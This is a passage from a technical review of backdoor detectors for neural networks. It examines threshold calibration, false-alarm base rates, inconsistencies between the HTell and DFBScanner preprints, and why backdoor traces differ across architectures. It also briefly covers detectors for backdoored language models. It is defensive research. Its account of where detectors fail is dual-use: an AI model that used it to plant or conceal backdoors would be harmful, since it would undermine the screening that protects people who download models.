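Other detectors have the same difficulty. In the DFBScanner preprint, Yu and colleagues found that the best thresholds for Neural Cleanse, the average-weight test and MM-BD changed with the architecture or dataset, so they reset them for each pairing. *SpecGuard* (2026), which monitors language models as they run, gave clean inputs an average score of about 0.68 for summaries and 0.83 for maths problems. Triggered inputs still scored far lower on average, but a threshold chosen for one kind of text could be wrong for another.

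### Calibration on models of known status

Yu and colleagues set both detectors' thresholds using reference models (85 clean and 485 backdoored for HTell, 160 clean and 864 backdoored for DFBScanner). For HTell, they choose the threshold for each architecture that detects the most backdoored models while keeping the false-positive rate below 5%. For DFBScanner, they choose the threshold with the highest F1 score.

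With 20 or fewer clean models, a single false alarm already reaches the 5% limit, so the threshold has to be above every clean score. If Yu and colleagues divided their 85 clean models evenly among the 20 pairings of architecture and dataset in the main benchmark, each pairing had about four.

A threshold set just above the highest of four clean scores gives only a weak guarantee, because a fifth clean model has a one in five chance of scoring higher than all four. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which calibrated a detector for language-model add-ons on four clean examples, warns that its threshold reflects only those four, not clean add-ons in general. HTell's false-positive rate in testing was much lower than one in five, so the gap between clean and backdoored scores was probably wide enough to leave a safety margin.

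Calibration also assumes that the defender knows the suspect model's architecture, which is easy to read from the model file. The defender also needs labelled images for a similar task to train the reference models, and these are harder to get.

The training recipe also matters, because a mismatch between the calibration and test models can cause false alarms. Yu and colleagues trained their models with the default settings of BackdoorBench, a toolkit for backdoor experiments, so their calibration and test models had much the same recipe. The detector in Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the weights of a fine-tuned language model with those of clean ones. It flagged two of six clean models whose training recipe differed from that of the reference models. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms without losing any detections.

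### Attacks missing from the calibration set

HTell assumes that the defender knows nothing about the attack, but Yu and colleagues trained extra calibration models specifically for backdoored encoders, clean-label attacks, all-to-all attacks and attacks that flip bits in a stored model. The results for these attacks therefore apply to a defender who already suspects the right type. The test on DFBA, an attack that edits the weights directly, is better evidence of how HTell handles an unknown attack. HTell kept its main calibration for this test, detected all 64 backdoored models and flagged none of the 64 clean ones.

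Yu and colleagues tested DFBScanner more systematically by recalibrating it with only half of the attacks. The fairest comparison is with another set they tried, which also had three backdoored models per attack but included every attack. Each cell gives the true-positive rate, then the false-positive rate, in per cent.

| Calibration set | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attack, one model each | 89.83 / 2.38 | 99.15 / 1.33 | 97.86 / 4.76 |
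| Every attack, three models each | 91.17 / 4.76 | 99.46 / 2.00 | 98.57 / 3.57 |
| Half the attacks, three models each | 88.17 / 3.17 | 98.45 / 1.33 | 96.79 / 4.76 |

Leaving half the attacks out of the calibration set lowered detection by 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1 on GTSRB and 1.8 on TinyImageNet. About half of the test models had attacks that were still in the set. If detection of those models didn't change, detection of the omitted attacks fell by about twice as much, or 6 points on CIFAR-10, which is still a modest loss.

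The first row suggests that calibration needs fewer backdoored models than the preprint used. Detection was about as good with one model per combination of attack, architecture and dataset, or about 150 models, as with the original set. The size of the original set is unclear, because the preprint describes it as two models per combination, which would make about 300 rather than 864.

All these attacks used the toolkit's default settings, with 10% of the training data poisoned. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) argues that such settings can change a model more than the backdoor requires, which makes the backdoor easier to detect. It proposes testing detectors on models trained with a low poisoning rate and a low learning rate, and only until the backdoor works. A threshold calibrated on strongly backdoored models may be too high to detect these.

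### Thresholds from clean models alone

A defender who calibrates only on clean models doesn't have to guess the attack. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) does this with a score much like HTell's. It takes one correctly classified picture from each class, adds random noise many times and records how often the network predicts each class. It then averages each class's share over the pictures and uses the largest average as the score, which again can't be lower than an even share.

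They compare the suspect's score with those of N clean models they train themselves. In the basic version, the p-value is

p = (number of clean models scoring at least as high as the suspect) / (N + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if p is at most 0.05. With ten clean models, the suspect has to score higher than all of them, since one clean model scoring as high would give p = 1/11, or 0.09. Xiang and colleagues prove a bound on this rule's false-positive rate. For ten clean models, the bound gives an average rate of 9%, though an unlucky draw of ten could raise it to 26% (the 95% limit). With 100 clean models, the average falls to about 6% and the limit to about 10%.

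The proof assumes that the reference models tend to score at least as high as the clean models the defender will test. Xiang and colleagues expect this because they train the reference models on a small set of images, which makes the scores more erratic.

They also assume that the defender has no accurate clean classifier for the same task, because a defender who had one could use it instead of the suspect. HTell and DFBScanner don't fit this assumption well, because their clean reference models are accurate classifiers for the suspect's task. Their calibration makes more sense for a model repository, which screens uploads for other people and can reuse the same thresholds many times.

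### Ranking a mixed collection

A defender without trusted reference models can still compare suspect models with one another. Yu and colleagues mixed clean and backdoored models with the same architecture and dataset, ranked them by HTell's score and measured the average precision. For each backdoored model, they calculated the share of models ranked at or above it that were backdoored, then averaged these shares. If the three backdoored models are ranked first, second and fourth, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3, or 92%.

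HTell's average precision ranged from 91% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.5% to 100% on GTSRB, across four architectures and four levels of contamination. The lowest result, 91%, was for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10 backdoored and 100 clean models, where a random ranking would score only about 9%.

The preprint lists the contamination levels as 10/100, 40/100, 70/10 and 100/100, but 70/10 is probably a misprint for 70/100. If 70/10 were correct, 88% of the collection would be backdoored, and HTell's 94% for ResNet-18 would be only a little better than a random ranking. The source of the 100 clean models of one architecture is also unclear, because the main benchmark has only 21 per architecture on CIFAR-10 and 25 on GTSRB.

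A ranking tells the defender which models to examine first, but not where to stop. Even a collection with no backdoors has a model at the top. The version of DFBScanner that compares models within a group does supply a cut-off, and Yu and colleagues tested it with one, two or three backdoored models in each group:

| Backdoored models per group | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
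|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 18 | 1 of 382 |
| 2 | 35 of 36 | 1 of 382 |
| 3 | 51 of 54 | 0 of 382 |

The calibrated version flagged 16 of the 382 clean models, so the comparison within groups had a lower false-alarm rate. Detection fell slightly as the number of backdoored models rose, as expected if they make one another look less unusual. Backdoored models never made up more than about a fifth of a group, whereas HTell's ranking still worked when half the models were backdoored. The DFBScanner trial may also have relied on some calibration, since the preprint doesn't explain how the defender would choose the indicators without reference models.

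### How many alarms are correct

The true-positive and false-positive rates don't give the probability that a flagged model is backdoored. That also depends on π, the share of scanned models that are backdoored:

P(backdoored, given an alarm) = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

In HTell's main test, the true-positive rate was 99.03% and the false-positive rate 2.11%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 scanned models.

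| Share of models backdoored | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 190 | 84% |
| 1% | 99 | 209 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 211 | 4.5% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, but the number of clean models that can set it off changes. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces this argument to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting network intrusions. He notes that most machine-learning detectors in that field still have false-positive rates of around 1%, which is too high when attacks are rare.

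HTell's main test used 5,276 models, of which 4,850 (92%) were backdoored. HTell raised 4,803 correct alarms and 9 false ones, so 99.8% of its alarms were correct. Almost no real collection would have such a high share of backdoored models, and *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that the share of correct alarms can mislead when a test set contains too many attacks.

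DFBScanner's F1-based threshold has the same problem. F1 counts a missed backdoor and a false alarm as about equally bad, and 84% of the calibration models are backdoored, so one percentage point of detection rate counts about five times as much as one point of false-alarm rate. If 1% of the models in a collection are backdoored, a defender who wants the fewest mistakes should count a point of false-alarm rate 99 times as much as a point of detection rate.

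A pass from HTell is more informative than an alarm when backdoors are rare. If 100 of 10,000 models are backdoored, HTell passes about 9,700 models, and only one of those is backdoored. This holds only for attacks like those in the benchmark. If every attacker froze a clean head, and HTell caught 10.7% of the backdoored models as it did on CIFAR-10, about 89 of the 100 backdoored models would pass.

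### How uncertain the false-positive rate is

HTell's false-alarm rate of 2.11% comes from 9 false alarms on 426 clean models. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true rate runs from the rate at which nine or more false alarms would occur only 2.5% of the time to the rate at which nine or fewer would, which here is about 1.0% to 4.0%. If 1% of models are backdoored, the share of alarms that are correct could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 50%. *IDEA* (2026) also reports a Clopper–Pearson interval for its detector of backdoors in screen-operating agents.

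The figures for single datasets are even less certain. On TinyImageNet, HTell flagged 2 of 84 clean models, which gives an interval of 0.3% to 8.3% for the false-positive rate. On MNIST it flagged none of 20, but the true rate could be as high as 17%.

These intervals treat the clean models as independent draws from the population that the defender will scan, but many of them differ only in their random starting weights, and people who publish models use many other training recipes. *SecurityNet* (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on public benchmark models, and the detector flagged 20.9% of those for CIFAR-10 and 13.7% of those for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. After inspecting the reconstructed triggers, the researchers concluded that all the alarms were false. These false-alarm rates were far above those in the original Neural Cleanse experiments. Neither of the May 2026 preprints reports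 a similar check for HTell, so its rate on public models could also be higher.

Showing that a detector is good enough for rare backdoors would take a much larger test. If 0.1% of models are backdoored, the false-positive rate must be about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 clean models, even if none of them triggered a false alarm.

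### A second test after an alarm

A fast detector with too many false alarms is still useful for choosing which models to put through a slow test. If 1% of 10,000 models are backdoored, HTell flags about 308, so the slow test runs on about 3% of the collection.

Suppose the second test detects 90% of backdoored models, flags 5% of clean ones and makes its mistakes independently of HTell. A second alarm then multiplies the odds that the model is backdoored by 90/5, or 18. If 1% of models are backdoored, this raises the probability from 32% to about 90%. If 0.1% are backdoored, it raises the probability from 4.5% to about 46%. BARBIE would add much less, because it flagged 88% of backdoored models and 59% of clean ones in the HTell experiments. Its alarm multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the probability from 32% to 41% when 1% of models are backdoored.

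Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Rerunning HTell with new random probes gives nearly the same scores, so it adds almost no evidence. DFBScanner examines the same head, so a clean model with one naturally dominant class could set off both detectors.

Trigger inversion is a better choice because it searches for an input that exploits the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the US programme's competitions, especially as models grew. HTell also reduces the computation needed for the search by identifying a suspect class. With 200 classes, the defender can start with one search on the suspect class and a few on other classes for comparison, to judge whether the suspect class's trigger is unusually small. The defender can then put that trigger on clean pictures that the search didn't use and count how often the network predicts the suspect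 class.

A working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues found that honestly trained models can develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker may be able to exploit these too, so a reliable trigger is a reason to reject the model even if nobody planted it.

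## Accuracy and speed compared with optimisation-based detectors

In the HTell preprint, Yu and colleagues compare HTell with seven earlier detectors. One is DQ, the average-weight test of Fields and colleagues, and the other six run an optimisation for each class. HTell detects the most backdoored models, raises the fewest false alarms and takes milliseconds, while the six optimisation-based detectors take minutes or hours on average. HTell's speed advantage follows from how the detectors work, but its accuracy advantage is harder to judge because other researchers got much better results from some of the same detectors.

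### What the slower detectors optimise

Neural Cleanse runs trigger inversion for each class, then checks whether any recovered patch is unusually small. Suppose the patches for ten classes cover 10, 58, 62, 66, 70, 74, 78, 82, 86 and 90 pixels. The median is 72, and the median distance from it is 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, then divides the smallest patch's distance from the median, 62, by the result. This gives 4.2, and Neural Cleanse flags any value above 2. Trigger inversion takes nearly all the running time, since it requires forward and backward passes through the whole network.

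FeatureRE, which Wang and colleagues built on their work on trigger features, also covers triggers that aren't patches. It searches for a transformation of the whole picture and a mask over the latent features. The transformed pictures must still look like the originals, but their masked features must have nearly the same values from one picture to the next. Those values must also make the later layers predict the target class. Each step again runs pictures forward and backward through the whole network, and also updates the small network that transforms them.

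MM-BD needs no pictures and doesn't reconstruct a trigger. It starts from random noise and uses gradients to find the largest margin by which each class can beat all the others:

Mᵢ = max over x of [ zᵢ(x) − max over j ≠ i of zⱼ(x) ]

A class whose largest margin is far above the rest is the suspected target. The search runs through the whole network, once for each class.

FreeEagle saves time by cutting the network near the middle and using only the later layers. For each class, it optimises an artificial latent feature at the cut to maximise that class's logit, then looks for outliers among the logits. Each step takes less computation than in MM-BD, but the number of searches is the same.

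BARBIE usually makes the same kind of cut. Zhang, Bai and colleagues, in *BARBIE* (2025), optimise two latent features for each class. One makes the later layers predict the class, and the other also pushes down the probabilities of the remaining classes. For each ordered pair of classes b and k, BARBIE then mixes a feature of each,

(1 − β) v_b + β v_k

and finds the smallest share β at which the later layers predict k. For example, suppose the later layers are linear, v_b gives class b a lead of 6 over k, and v_k gives k a lead of 2 over b. In the mixture, b leads by 6(1 − β) − 2β, which reaches zero at β = 0.75. A high share means that b's feature dominates k's.

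A backdoor can raise or lower these shares. In a preliminary test with real images, the target class's average share was 0.65 in a model with a patch trigger and 0.17 in one whose trigger changes from image to image. BARBIE therefore records the range of each value in clean models and checks for values above or below that range.

### A search without gradients

All these detectors use backpropagation, but *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs triggers through a search that uses only forward passes. It assumes the defender has a few clean images and can submit images to the model, but can't inspect the model's internals and has no reference models.

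The defender chooses a kind of trigger, such as a patch, a blended pattern, a filter or a warp. DeBackdoor starts with a random trigger of that kind and makes small random changes to it. For a patch, it might alter a pixel, move the patch or change its shape. It then applies the old and new triggers to a small batch of clean images and compares how well they work.

DeBackdoor keeps the new trigger if it works better, and sometimes if it works worse. The chance of accepting a worse trigger starts high and falls towards zero. This method, called simulated annealing, helps the search escape from a mediocre trigger that no single small change can improve.

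The attack success rate is too coarse to guide such a search, because with 20 pictures it moves in steps of 5 percentage points. A change that raises the target's probability from 10% to 30% on every picture may not alter any prediction, which would leave the rate the same. Popovic and colleagues use a continuous version that rises with such changes and has a correlation of 0.9998 with the ordinary rate. With small modifications to this measure, the same search covers all-to-one, all-to-all and single-source, single-target attacks. They report almost perfect detection across their settings.

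DeBackdoor shows that a detector can avoid gradients and still need a long search. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so leaving it out cuts the computation per step by about two thirds, but each step also provides much less information. For a 32 × 32 colour image, one backward pass gives the effect of a small change to each of the 3,072 pixel values. Measuring those effects separately would take 3,072 extra forward passes.

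HTell is faster mainly because it skips the search that optimisation-based detectors run. Avoiding the backward pass accounts for only a factor of about three.

### The published comparison

For the comparison, Yu and colleagues used 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models, a subset of their main benchmark that kept the slow detectors' running time manageable. The models cover two architectures on MNIST, seven each on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and four on TinyImageNet, including a vision transformer. The backdoored models cover ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, seven on TinyImageNet and only BadNets on MNIST. The triggers include fixed patches, blended patterns, warps and patterns generated for each image. GTSRB supplies 840 of the backdoored models, or 62%, so it strongly influences the overall rates.

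| Detector | True-positive rate (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Mean time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | 98.96 | 1.72 | 12 ms |
| BARBIE | 87.85 | 59.05 | 6,108 s |
| DQ | 57.78 | 15.51 | 0.22 ms |
| Neural Cleanse | 47.19 | 15.09 | Not given |
| FeatureRE | 44.0 | 11.64 | 12,058 s |
| MM-BD | 35.1 | 19.4 | 412 s |
| FreeEagle | 35.04 | 12.5 | 538 s |
| DF-TND | 7.33 | 9.05 | 8,937 s |

(DF-TND measures how easily small changes to an image push it into each class.)

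A detector that flags models at random has equal true-positive and false-positive rates, so the gap between the two is a better guide to accuracy than either rate alone. The gap is 97 percentage points for HTell, 42 for DQ, 29 for BARBIE and 16 for MM-BD. BARBIE has the second-highest detection rate, but it also flags most of the clean models.

BARBIE's detection rate is also easier to achieve, because the other detectors must identify the target class to score a hit. Some of FreeEagle's or MM-BD's misses may therefore be models that they flagged but paired with the wrong class. HTell met the stricter standard, so the detection rates understate its lead over BARBIE.

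### How the running times grow

CIFAR-10 and GTSRB make a good test of how the number of classes affects speed, since Yu and colleagues used the same seven architectures for both.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | GTSRB, 43 classes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 15.9 s | 64.7 s | 4.1 times |
| FreeEagle | 65.6 s | 274 s | 4.2 times |
| FeatureRE | 354.5 s | 2,676 s | 7.5 times |
| Neural Cleanse | 376.7 s | 4,230 s | 11.2 times |
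| BARBIE | 176.7 s | 3,626 s | 20.5 times |
| HTell | 8.5 ms | 13.0 ms | 1.5 times |

With 4.3 times as many classes, MM-BD and FreeEagle take about four times as long, as expected because they run one search per class. This growth is linear, although Yu and colleagues call the repetition "exponential". BARBIE's time rises much faster because it compares every ordered pair of classes. The number of pairs increases from 90 to 1,806, a factor of 20.1, which is close to the measured increase in time.

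Zhang and colleagues report much shorter times for BARBIE, 1.54 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 92.65 seconds on GTSRB. They give these times when describing the comparison of class pairs, so the figures may exclude the time spent optimising the latent features. They also used only one architecture per dataset.

Yu and colleagues say HTell is more than 30,000 times as fast as gradient-based detectors. This matches the ratio of mean times for MM-BD, the fastest of the six, and HTell, but the ratio is about 1,600 on MNIST, 1,900 on CIFAR-10, 5,000 on GTSRB and 118,000 on TinyImageNet. TinyImageNet models make up a fifth of the benchmark but account for 90% of MM-BD's total running time.

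This speed matters most to users who check many models. A developer checking one downloaded model can easily wait seven minutes for MM-BD, but checking a repository of 10,000 models like those in the benchmark would take about two minutes of computation with HTell, 48 days with MM-BD and nearly two years with BARBIE.

Speed also matters if an attacker can alter a model while it is in use, for example by flipping bits in memory. The defender then has to repeat the scan regularly, and a 12-millisecond scan every minute takes almost no computing time. Yu and colleagues stress that the weight-editing attack DFBA plants a backdoor in about 11 milliseconds, but a scan doesn't have to be that fast if it finishes before anyone uses the model.

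### Inconsistencies in the two preprints

The table gives Neural Cleanse an overall detection rate of 47.19%, which is wrong. Its rates for the four datasets are 100%, 52.78%, 54.16% and 61.07%, which average 56.1% when weighted by the number of models. The DFBScanner preprint by Yu and colleagues has the same kind of error. It gives an overall rate of 45.33%, but the rates by dataset imply 58.3%.

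Some of the rates in the HTell preprint also don't match the number of models in its benchmark. It reports that Neural Cleanse detected 52.78% of 210 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, but 110 models would be 52.38% and 111 would be 52.86%. The reported rate matches 95 of the 180 models in the DFBScanner benchmark. Similarly, the 12.82% false-alarm rate on GTSRB matches 10 of 78 clean models but no whole number out of 91. Yu and colleagues seem to have reused results from the smaller DFBScanner benchmark.

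BARBIE's results went in the other direction, from the HTell preprint to the DFBScanner preprint. Its row is identical in both, including the mean time, although the benchmarks differ in size. The rates correspond exactly to flagging 1,186 of 1,350 backdoored models and 137 of 232 clean models in the HTell benchmark, but they don't fit the DFBScanner benchmark. For example, BARBIE can't have flagged 15% of the 22 clean MNIST models in the DFBScanner benchmark, since three would be 13.6% and four would be 18.2%.

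On TinyImageNet, four baselines have lower detection rates in the HTell preprint than in the DFBScanner preprint, although both benchmarks have 280 backdoored and 44 clean models and each baseline has the same false-positive rate and running time in both. The HTell and DFBScanner preprints respectively report detection rates of 20.0% and 34.3% for MM-BD, 15.7% and 24.3% for FreeEagle, 61.1% and 69.6% for Neural Cleanse, and 0.7% and 26.8% for DF-TND. Neither preprint explains the difference. The backdoored models may differ, or the HTell preprint may apply a stricter rule about identifying the target class.

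These errors are too small to account for HTell's lead. Neural Cleanse's overall rate, corrected to 56.1%, is still more than 40 points below HTell's.

On GTSRB and TinyImageNet, Yu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and DF-TND only on the "putative" target class, a shortcut that could matter more. According to the DFBScanner preprint, the running times still cover all classes, and the shortcut had a negligible effect on accuracy.

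The effect on Neural Cleanse is hard to assess. Searching only one class leaves no other patches for comparison, so the outlier test can't work in its original form, and neither preprint explains what replaced it. The shortcut could also help the baselines if the putative class was the true target, because the experimenters would then have given the detector the target class, which it would normally have to find.

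### Results from other tests

Zhang and colleagues tested BARBIE, FreeEagle and other detectors on 200 clean models per dataset and 200 backdoored models per attack. The table below gives the range of their results over six attacks that work on every source class, alongside the average results in the HTell preprint. Each cell gives the true-positive rate, then the false-positive rate, in per cent.

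| Detector and dataset | Zhang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BARBIE, MNIST | 98.0–100 / 2.3 | 95.0 / 15.0 |
| BARBIE, CIFAR-10 | 96.8–100 / 3.7 | 86.2 / 62.3 |
| BARBIE, GTSRB | 97.7–100 / 0.3 | 86.7 / 61.5 |
| BARBIE, TinyImageNet | 91.7–100 / 5.5 | 92.1 / 68.2 |
| FreeEagle, MNIST | 23.8–98.6 / 2.7–7.0 | 35.0 / 10.0 |
| FreeEagle, CIFAR-10 | 38.8–100 / 4.3–6.7 | 25.7 / 16.9 |
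| FreeEagle, GTSRB | 94.3–100 / 0–6.7 | 43.8 / 12.1 |
| FreeEagle, TinyImageNet | 0–86.0 / 1.6–7.6 | 15.7 / 6.8 |

The largest difference is in BARBIE's false alarms. The two groups agree that FreeEagle struggles on TinyImageNet, where it detected none of the models with patch or blended triggers in Zhang and colleagues' test, but they disagree sharply about its performance on GTSRB.

The results differ most for patch triggers on MNIST. Yu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected all the backdoored models and FreeEagle detected 35%, while Zhang and colleagues found rates of 21% for Neural Cleanse and 99% for FreeEagle. Both groups had reset the thresholds for their own models. The networks were different, and Yu and colleagues had only 20 backdoored MNIST models, but if the ranking of two detectors can reverse between benchmarks, one benchmark isn't a reliable guide to their general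 quality.

Detectors that don't optimise for each class can also do worse in other researchers' tests than in their developers' tests. MNTD, which uses learned probes, did well when its developers tested it. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers, it detected 41% of the backdoored models and flagged 59% of the clean ones, which is worse than guessing. DQ's detection rate also fell when Yu and colleagues tested it.

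### Why BARBIE raised so many false alarms

Yu and colleagues suggest that BARBIE did badly because their clean models were trained from scratch with different random seeds. This is possible, but the 200 clean models Zhang and colleagues had for each dataset presumably had different seeds too.

Architecture doesn't fully explain the gap either. Zhang and colleagues used VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and GoogLeNet for GTSRB, and Yu and colleagues tested both pairings in a separate experiment with patch triggers. On VGG16, BARBIE detected 31 of 32 backdoored models and flagged 1 of 20 clean ones, which is close to the original result. On GoogLeNet, it detected every backdoored model but flagged 15 of 20 clean ones, whereas Zhang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.29% for the same pairing.

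A shortage of clean models for calibration is a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues set BARBIE's normal ranges using 30% of their clean models, which gave them 60 for each dataset. Yu and colleagues had 150 clean models for calibrating the baselines across 20 pairings of architecture and dataset, or seven or eight per pairing.

If a defender records the lowest and highest values of an indicator among n clean models, the chance that another clean model falls outside that range is 2/(n + 1), or 3.3% for 60 models and 25% for seven. On a ten-class model, BARBIE checks 90 class pairs, 20 averages, 10 differences and several summary statistics, so a clean model can look abnormal on any of more than 100 values.

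BARBIE widens the ranges to allow for this. Without the widening, its false-positive rate in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments was between 16% and 22%, even with 60 clean models. They found that false alarms fell sharply as they added more clean models.

Two other results from the HTell preprint support this explanation. For the test on backdoored encoders, Yu and colleagues trained 40 additional clean classifiers to calibrate BARBIE, and it then flagged only 6 of 60 clean models. In the all-to-all test, they had at most about five clean models for each pairing. BARBIE flagged 8 of 15 clean VGG16 models on CIFAR-10 in that test, after flagging 1 of 20 for the same pairing earlier. The tests also differ in other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of calibration.

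BARBIE's settings may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues chose the amount of widening separately for each dataset, and more widening reduces both false alarms and correct detections. Yu and colleagues used the official code and reset the "thresholds" for each pairing, but it isn't clear whether this included the widening.

Rerunning both detectors on the same models, while varying only the number of clean models used for calibration, would help show whether calibration is the main cause of BARBIE's 59% false-positive rate. If it is, the rate mostly reflects BARBIE's need for reference models. That need is still a practical disadvantage, because HTell's false-positive rate stayed below 2% with only about four clean models per pairing.

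### Why the other baselines did badly

A small calibration set could also explain the false alarms from some of the other baselines. If the threshold is just above the highest of seven or eight clean scores, another clean model has an 11% to 13% chance of exceeding it. FeatureRE and FreeEagle have false-positive rates within this range, at 11.64% and 12.5%. Yu and colleagues don't say in the HTell preprint how they chose the baseline thresholds, so this may be a coincidence.

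Strict thresholds don't explain the low detection rates. With thresholds loose enough to flag an eighth of the clean models, FreeEagle detected only 35% of the backdoored ones. Part of the reason is the range of attacks. Neural Cleanse looks for small patches, which most of the ten attacks don't use. Yu and colleagues report that the method did well on BadNets and failed on more complex triggers.

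The requirement to identify the target class could explain some of the remaining gap, since Zhang and colleagues counted any correct alarm as a hit. Yu and colleagues could check this by reporting how many backdoored models each baseline flagged, regardless of which class it named.

Accuracy may also depend on the number of optimisation steps. Yu and colleagues ran BARBIE with the same number of steps on networks of different sizes. With 10% of the training data poisoned, it detected 16 of 16 backdoored ResNet-18 models, 6 of 16 ResNet-34 models and 2 of 16 ResNet-50 models. They suggest that larger networks need more steps, which would improve detection but make BARBIE even slower. Optimisation-based detectors can miss a backdoor if they stop searching too soon, so they have to trade speed against accuracy. HTell doesn't have this trade-off because it doesn't search.

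### The TrojAI competitions

All the HTell results come from its developers, and the DFBScanner preprint isn't an independent check because it shares authors with HTell. The US programme TrojAI provides independent evaluations of the broader detector families. Its test teams ran submitted detectors on models that the developers couldn't examine, which prevented them from tuning detectors directly to the test set.

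Reese and colleagues rank trigger inversion above weight analysis for large models. In the HTell comparison, however, the weight test DQ did slightly better than Neural Cleanse and clearly better than FeatureRE, both of which use trigger inversion.

The two rankings don't cover the same methods. The TrojAI teams, which included Guangyu Shen, first author of the K-Arm paper on faster trigger inversion, and Shiqing Ma, a co-author of FeatureRE, improved their methods over several rounds. The HTell comparison includes neither K-Arm nor the later competition versions. It shows that HTell beats Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE as Yu and colleagues ran them, but not that HTell beats the best trigger inversion methods.

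TrojAI's broader results are also not a basis for predicting how HTell would perform on sequestered image classifiers. Testing it on them would be valuable because someone else would choose the architectures, attacks and training settings.

### What a recovered trigger adds

Anyone who doubts HTell's calibration has good reason to doubt its alarms. If a detector recovers a trigger, however, others can test that trigger on new images without any reference models.

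Popovic and colleagues base their detector on this test, treating any trigger with a high attack success rate as a vulnerability. The trigger must also be small or hard to notice, because a large enough patch can make a clean network predict almost any class.

The trigger also helps the defender decide what to do next. Its shape and position show whether an attacker could use it in practice, for example as a sticker on a road sign. The defender can screen incoming pictures for it, or retrain the network on correctly labelled pictures that carry it. Retraining may not remove the whole backdoor, though. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem.

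If trigger inversion fails, the defender knows only that the search found no trigger of the kind it looked for. A search for patches, for example, can miss a warping trigger. Even when the search recovers a pattern, it may differ from the one the attacker planted. HTell doesn't require a guess about the trigger's form, but it can't show which input would set off the backdoor.

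## Why the signature changes between attacks, architectures and training runs

Yu and colleagues planted the same patch triggers in several architectures trained on CIFAR-10. The average-weight test, DQ, detected every backdoored GoogLeNet model but almost no VGG16 models and no PreActResNet-18 models. So the same attack can raise the target's average weight in one architecture and not in another. The type of attack, the poisoning rate and other training settings also affect what a detector can find.

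### Architecture and dataset

The table gives the share of backdoored models that three detectors found in the patch experiment, in per cent.

| Architecture | DQ, CIFAR-10 | DQ, GTSRB | MM-BD, CIFAR-10 | MM-BD, GTSRB | HTell, CIFAR-10 | HTell, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 100 | 100 | 6 | 18 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 97 | 100 | 25 | 78 | 97 | 100 |
| EfficientNet | 59 | 78 | 88 | 43 | 97 | 98 |
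| VGG16 | 3 | 45 | 19 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 0 | 0 | 47 | 95 | 97 | 95 |

DQ performs best on GoogLeNet, the architecture on which MM-BD performs worst. DQ examines only the final layer, while MM-BD searches through the whole network. The trace of a backdoor seems to take a different form in each architecture, since both detectors would do badly on the same architectures if some simply weakened every trace.

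The dataset affects detection even when the architecture stays the same. In the DFBScanner version of this experiment, DQ detected 1 of 32 CNN6 models on CIFAR-10 and 34 of 40 on GTSRB. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network with many classes can learn the backdoor by adjusting a small part of the final layer, whereas CNN6 on CIFAR-10 has to change its features more broadly. They don't test this by varying only the number of classes, and MM-BD's results for EfficientNet show the opposite pattern, with 88% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on GTSRB.

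The patch's design can matter as much as either. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected one of the eight patches in every model except the GoogLeNet ones, but it detected another in only 4 of 20 models.

### How the trace moves within the final layer

In the DFBScanner preprint, Yu and colleagues plotted the weights in each row of the final layer for several backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. The attacks included BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colour levels in a picture, and ISSBA, which hides a different trigger in each picture.

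| Network and attack | Target row's weights overall | Other signs in the target class |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Blended | Ordinary | Largest bias, highest upper quartile |
| GoogLeNet, Blended | Largest | Ordinary median, highest upper quartile |
| EfficientNet, BppAttack | Largest | Largest bias |
| PreActResNet-18, BppAttack | Pulled down | Long tail of low weights |
| PreActResNet-18, ISSBA | Pulled down | Long tail of low weights |

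The last two rows suggest why DQ fails on PreActResNet-18. DQ flags a class whose average weight is unusually high, but the backdoor lowered the target class's average weight in these two models.

A detector can catch a change in one tail of a class's weights and miss an equal change in the other. Take a row of 512 weights with length 1 and an average of zero, as in the earlier examples, and suppose the weights follow a bell curve. If training raises the highest quarter of the weights by 0.04 each, the median doesn't move but the average rises by 0.01, which was enough in the earlier example to give a class more than half of the probability under uniform probes. If training instead lowers the lowest quarter by 0.04 each, the average falls by 0.01 and the class gets only about 1% of the probability. DQ and uniform probes would then both point to some other class.

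The row's length grows by about a third in both cases, because squaring removes the sign. Gaussian probes respond to length, so they can detect either change, which agrees with HTell's high detection rate on PreActResNet-18.

The lowered average is a plausible explanation for DQ's zero in the patch experiment, but it is unconfirmed because each plot shows a single training run and none of the PreActResNet-18 models in the table has a patch trigger.

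### Two attacks designed to evade detection

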